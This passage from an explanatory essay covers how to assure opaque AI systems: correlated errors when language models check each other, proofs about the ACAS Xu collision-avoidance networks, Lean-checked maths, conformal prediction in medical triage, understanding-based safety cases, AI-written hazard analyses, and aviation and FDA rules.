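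Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

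Language models' answers to ordinary questions overlap in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rates. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so better models may not be better at checking each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote sometimes missed the right answer because the models that were wrong mostly agreed with one another.

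When two language models agree, their confidence doesn't necessarily show whether they are right. In a test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave the same shared wrong answers when asked repeatedly. The test had only 46 questions, too few to settle how often this happens. A company that uses one language model to check another will probably catch some mistakes, but it has to measure how often both are wrong together. For rare failures, that takes nearly as much testing as it would without a checker.

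### Proofs about a neural network

Sometimes engineers can prove something about the opaque system itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations, but the tables needed about 2 gigabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

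In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can determine whether any input in a given range breaks the property. But there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The group's program, Reluplex, made the proofs feasible by eliminating most of the combinations without trying them.

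They proved that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network never recommends "no alert". The proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, which testing could not do, and it did not require understanding how the network reaches its advice. They also found counterexamples to some other properties, and some proof attempts ran out of time.

A network can have such properties and still let aircraft collide, because each proof covers a single piece of advice and a collision results from a series of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed entire encounters and found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. These networks came from an early prototype, not a product in service, but researchers had been using them as a test case for five years, mostly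 without asking whether they prevented collisions.

Scale is another limit. Newer programs can prove that some image classifiers with many millions of parameters (the numbers set in training) won't change their answer if a picture changes very slightly, but today's large language models are thousands of times bigger. The proofs can also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used these tiny rounding errors to construct pictures that networks misclassified even though a verification program had ruled this out.

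### Proving the right thing

Mathematics is the field where proof works best as a check on AI. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core is a small program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. This is very close to Littlewood and Rushby's arrangement, in which an opaque system proposes answers and a simple one that might well be perfect checks them. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can believe the result without knowing how the model found it. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors.

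She still has to read the statement that the model proved. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers have a type that doesn't allow negatives. Someone who overlooks this can write a theorem that looks right and get a correct proof of something they didn't mean. Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking its proof, but the person checking has to understand what the theorem was supposed to say.

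Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. A proof can't reveal them because it only compares the software with its requirements. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To prevent the crew from accidentally braking in the air, its software kept the reverse thrust and wing spoilers off until it detected a landing from the weight on both main legs and the speed of the wheels. The pilots had tilted the aircraft to allow for a crosswind, so one leg touched down about nine seconds after the other, and the wheels skated over the water instead of spinning up. Although the software had met its specification, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

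Nobody can write the specification for a learned system that interprets pictures, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel brightness the way an engineer can define "approaching" with an equation. Researchers instead prove that small changes to a picture won't change the label the network gives it. This is useful when the label is right, but if the network has labelled a pedestrian as a shadow, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on slightly changed versions of the picture.

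### Knowing when not to answer

A system could also pass a case to a person instead of answering when it is likely to be wrong. Deciding when to do this is hard because a network's confidence scores may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction is a popular statistical method for making that decision.

Suppose a hospital's model gives each scan a probability of being benign and a probability of being malignant. The hospital takes 999 earlier scans with known diagnoses that the model didn't train on, and for each one calculates a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then finds the 950th smallest score, say 0.8. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose misfit score would be 0.8 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least a 20% chance. If the model gives benign a 90% chance, the list contains only "benign".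 If it gives benign a 60% chance, the list contains both diagnoses, and the scan goes to a radiologist.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones, the true diagnosis will be on the list at least 95% of the time. Her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 950 lowest. This holds for any model, even a useless one, but a useless model would put both diagnoses on most of the lists and leave the radiologist with nearly all the work.

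The guarantee is an average, though, so a system could meet it while missing every brain bleed among the headache patients. The hospital can fix this by calibrating separately on patients with bleeds. But to promise that the system will miss no more than 1 bleed in 1,000, the hospital needs at least 999 earlier cases. With fewer, the calculation gives no usable threshold. The 95% also covers all patients, not just those who get a single answer. If the system lists both diagnoses for a fifth of the scans, it can't be wrong about those, so an overall error rate of 5% could mean 6.25% among the rest.

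The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If a new scanner makes the pictures grainier, the model may give the true diagnosis a probability below 20% on three scans in ten. The lists will then include the true diagnosis only 70% of the time, but the hospital will still believe the figure is 95%. The lists won't necessarily get longer, because a model can give a wrong diagnosis a high probability when pictures are unlike any it has seen. The method would therefore fail just when the hospital most needed the system to decline.

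Statisticians have developed versions that adjust the threshold after each error. These work well when the correct answer is soon known, as in weather forecasting, where forecasters could correct a drift within days. But they keep the error rate near its target only in the long run, and errors have to happen before they can adjust. Other versions correct for a difference between the old patients and the new ones, but only if somebody knows what has changed.

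### Showing that the decision-maker understands

With all these methods, somebody still has to decide whether the wet floor, the new scanner or the wording of a requirement matters. Barrett and colleagues want the person who signs a safety case to show that she understands it well enough to make that decision, and to say which parts she is taking on trust.

The method uses two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, is an extended safety case. Its writers have to list the simplifications they rely on, such as treating test conditions as a stand-in for real use, and argue that each is true enough for this decision. They also compare the case with experience in other fields and explain anything surprising. In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims that she sufficiently understands the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself,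 and why this is the right decision to be considering. She has to be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen under changed conditions, challenge it and revise it.

Some of the proposed tests would be hard for a reviewer to pass after reading only a summary. She might have to retell a formal argument in her own words, defend it without AI help, or find the logical flaw in a plausible argument written by a machine. She also has to record any unease about the case and look for its cause.

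A team of four with varied backgrounds tried this for 12 weeks by playing roles in a fictional robotics company, with support from the research leader and the method's developer. The team reported that the method changed the engineering as well as the paperwork. When they couldn't justify the deployment they had first considered, they added safeguards and narrowed the decision to whether to invest in more development and evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped write the safety case.

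That is encouraging, but the team was assessing its own work. Nobody took the tests of understanding, and the team had no evidence yet that the imaginary company's new safeguards would work. The safety case set a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it from anything. The team also had no comparison group using an ordinary safety case. It leaves open how much a chief executive can be expected to understand when she relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

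### Safety analyses written by AI

AI tools that write safety documents produce some useful material. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which 64% of a language model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT identified. When four leading models used a standard method for finding hazards in industrial plants, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote were valid.

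An engineer reviewing an AI's list of hazards can delete an invalid scenario, but she may not notice a missing one. Siddique argues that reading the list first narrows what she looks for, much as an unmarked mammogram can discourage a radiologist from searching it. She may spend most of her time checking the listed hazards, doubt her own ideas if they aren't on the list, and be given less time because the AI worked quickly.

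An invented example shows why the order of work could matter. Suppose that a machine has 100 hazards, of which an engineer alone would find 70 and an AI 50. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, the two lists together cover

1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%

But if she starts from the AI's list and then finds only 40% of what it missed, the total is 50 + 20 = 70, no more than she would have found without it. The 85% is probably optimistic, since an AI and an engineer may overlook the same obscure hazards, as the programmers and the coding tools did.

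Siddique recommends that engineers either do their own analysis before seeing the AI's, or use the AI only for chores such as formatting and cross-references. This is sensible and easy to try. However, he derived his results mathematically from assumed effects that nobody has yet measured in real safety engineers, and his figure of 60% to 70% of effort spent on checking is an estimate.

### What aviation and medical regulators ask for

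Rules for large aircraft require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of an aircraft type. In Rushby's explanation of the usual limit, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can happen no more than about once in a billion hours. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

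Since testing can't establish such a rate, the main software standard, now called DO-178C, requires evidence of how developers wrote and checked the code. They must also trace the code to written requirements. Developers can do this for the A320's landing logic, even if its requirements were flawed, but not for a neural network, because no individual number inside it corresponds to a requirement.

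In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of machine-learning components to define precisely the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the system stays within them in use. The guidance is not binding and covers systems that assist or work with people, not fully autonomous ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap, published the same year, proposes starting with less critical uses and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

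Developers can also use a monitor to check the learned component. Rushby notes that aviation guidelines already suggest that a system can reach the highest level of assurance when its main channel is developed to a lower level, if its monitor meets the highest level. ASTM F3269, a standard for small unmanned aircraft, describes how to contain a complex function in this way. But the monitor needs ordinary requirements and proof, so it is easier to build one that enforces an altitude limit than one that checks whether a runway has been recognised correctly.

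American rules for medical devices depend more on testing. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale. The makers have to describe the device and provide test results, but they don't have to explain how a network arrives at each answer. London recommended something similar, but he wanted trials that measure what happens to patients. Many of these devices reach hospitals without such a trial.

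The FDA also has a process for software updates, which can immediately make a device's track record out of date. A manufacturer may submit a plan in advance that lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can update the device within those limits without asking again. But the plan binds only the manufacturer. A hospital can start using the device on a different kind of patient, or change who reviews its results, and the FDA may hear about it only if something goes wrong.
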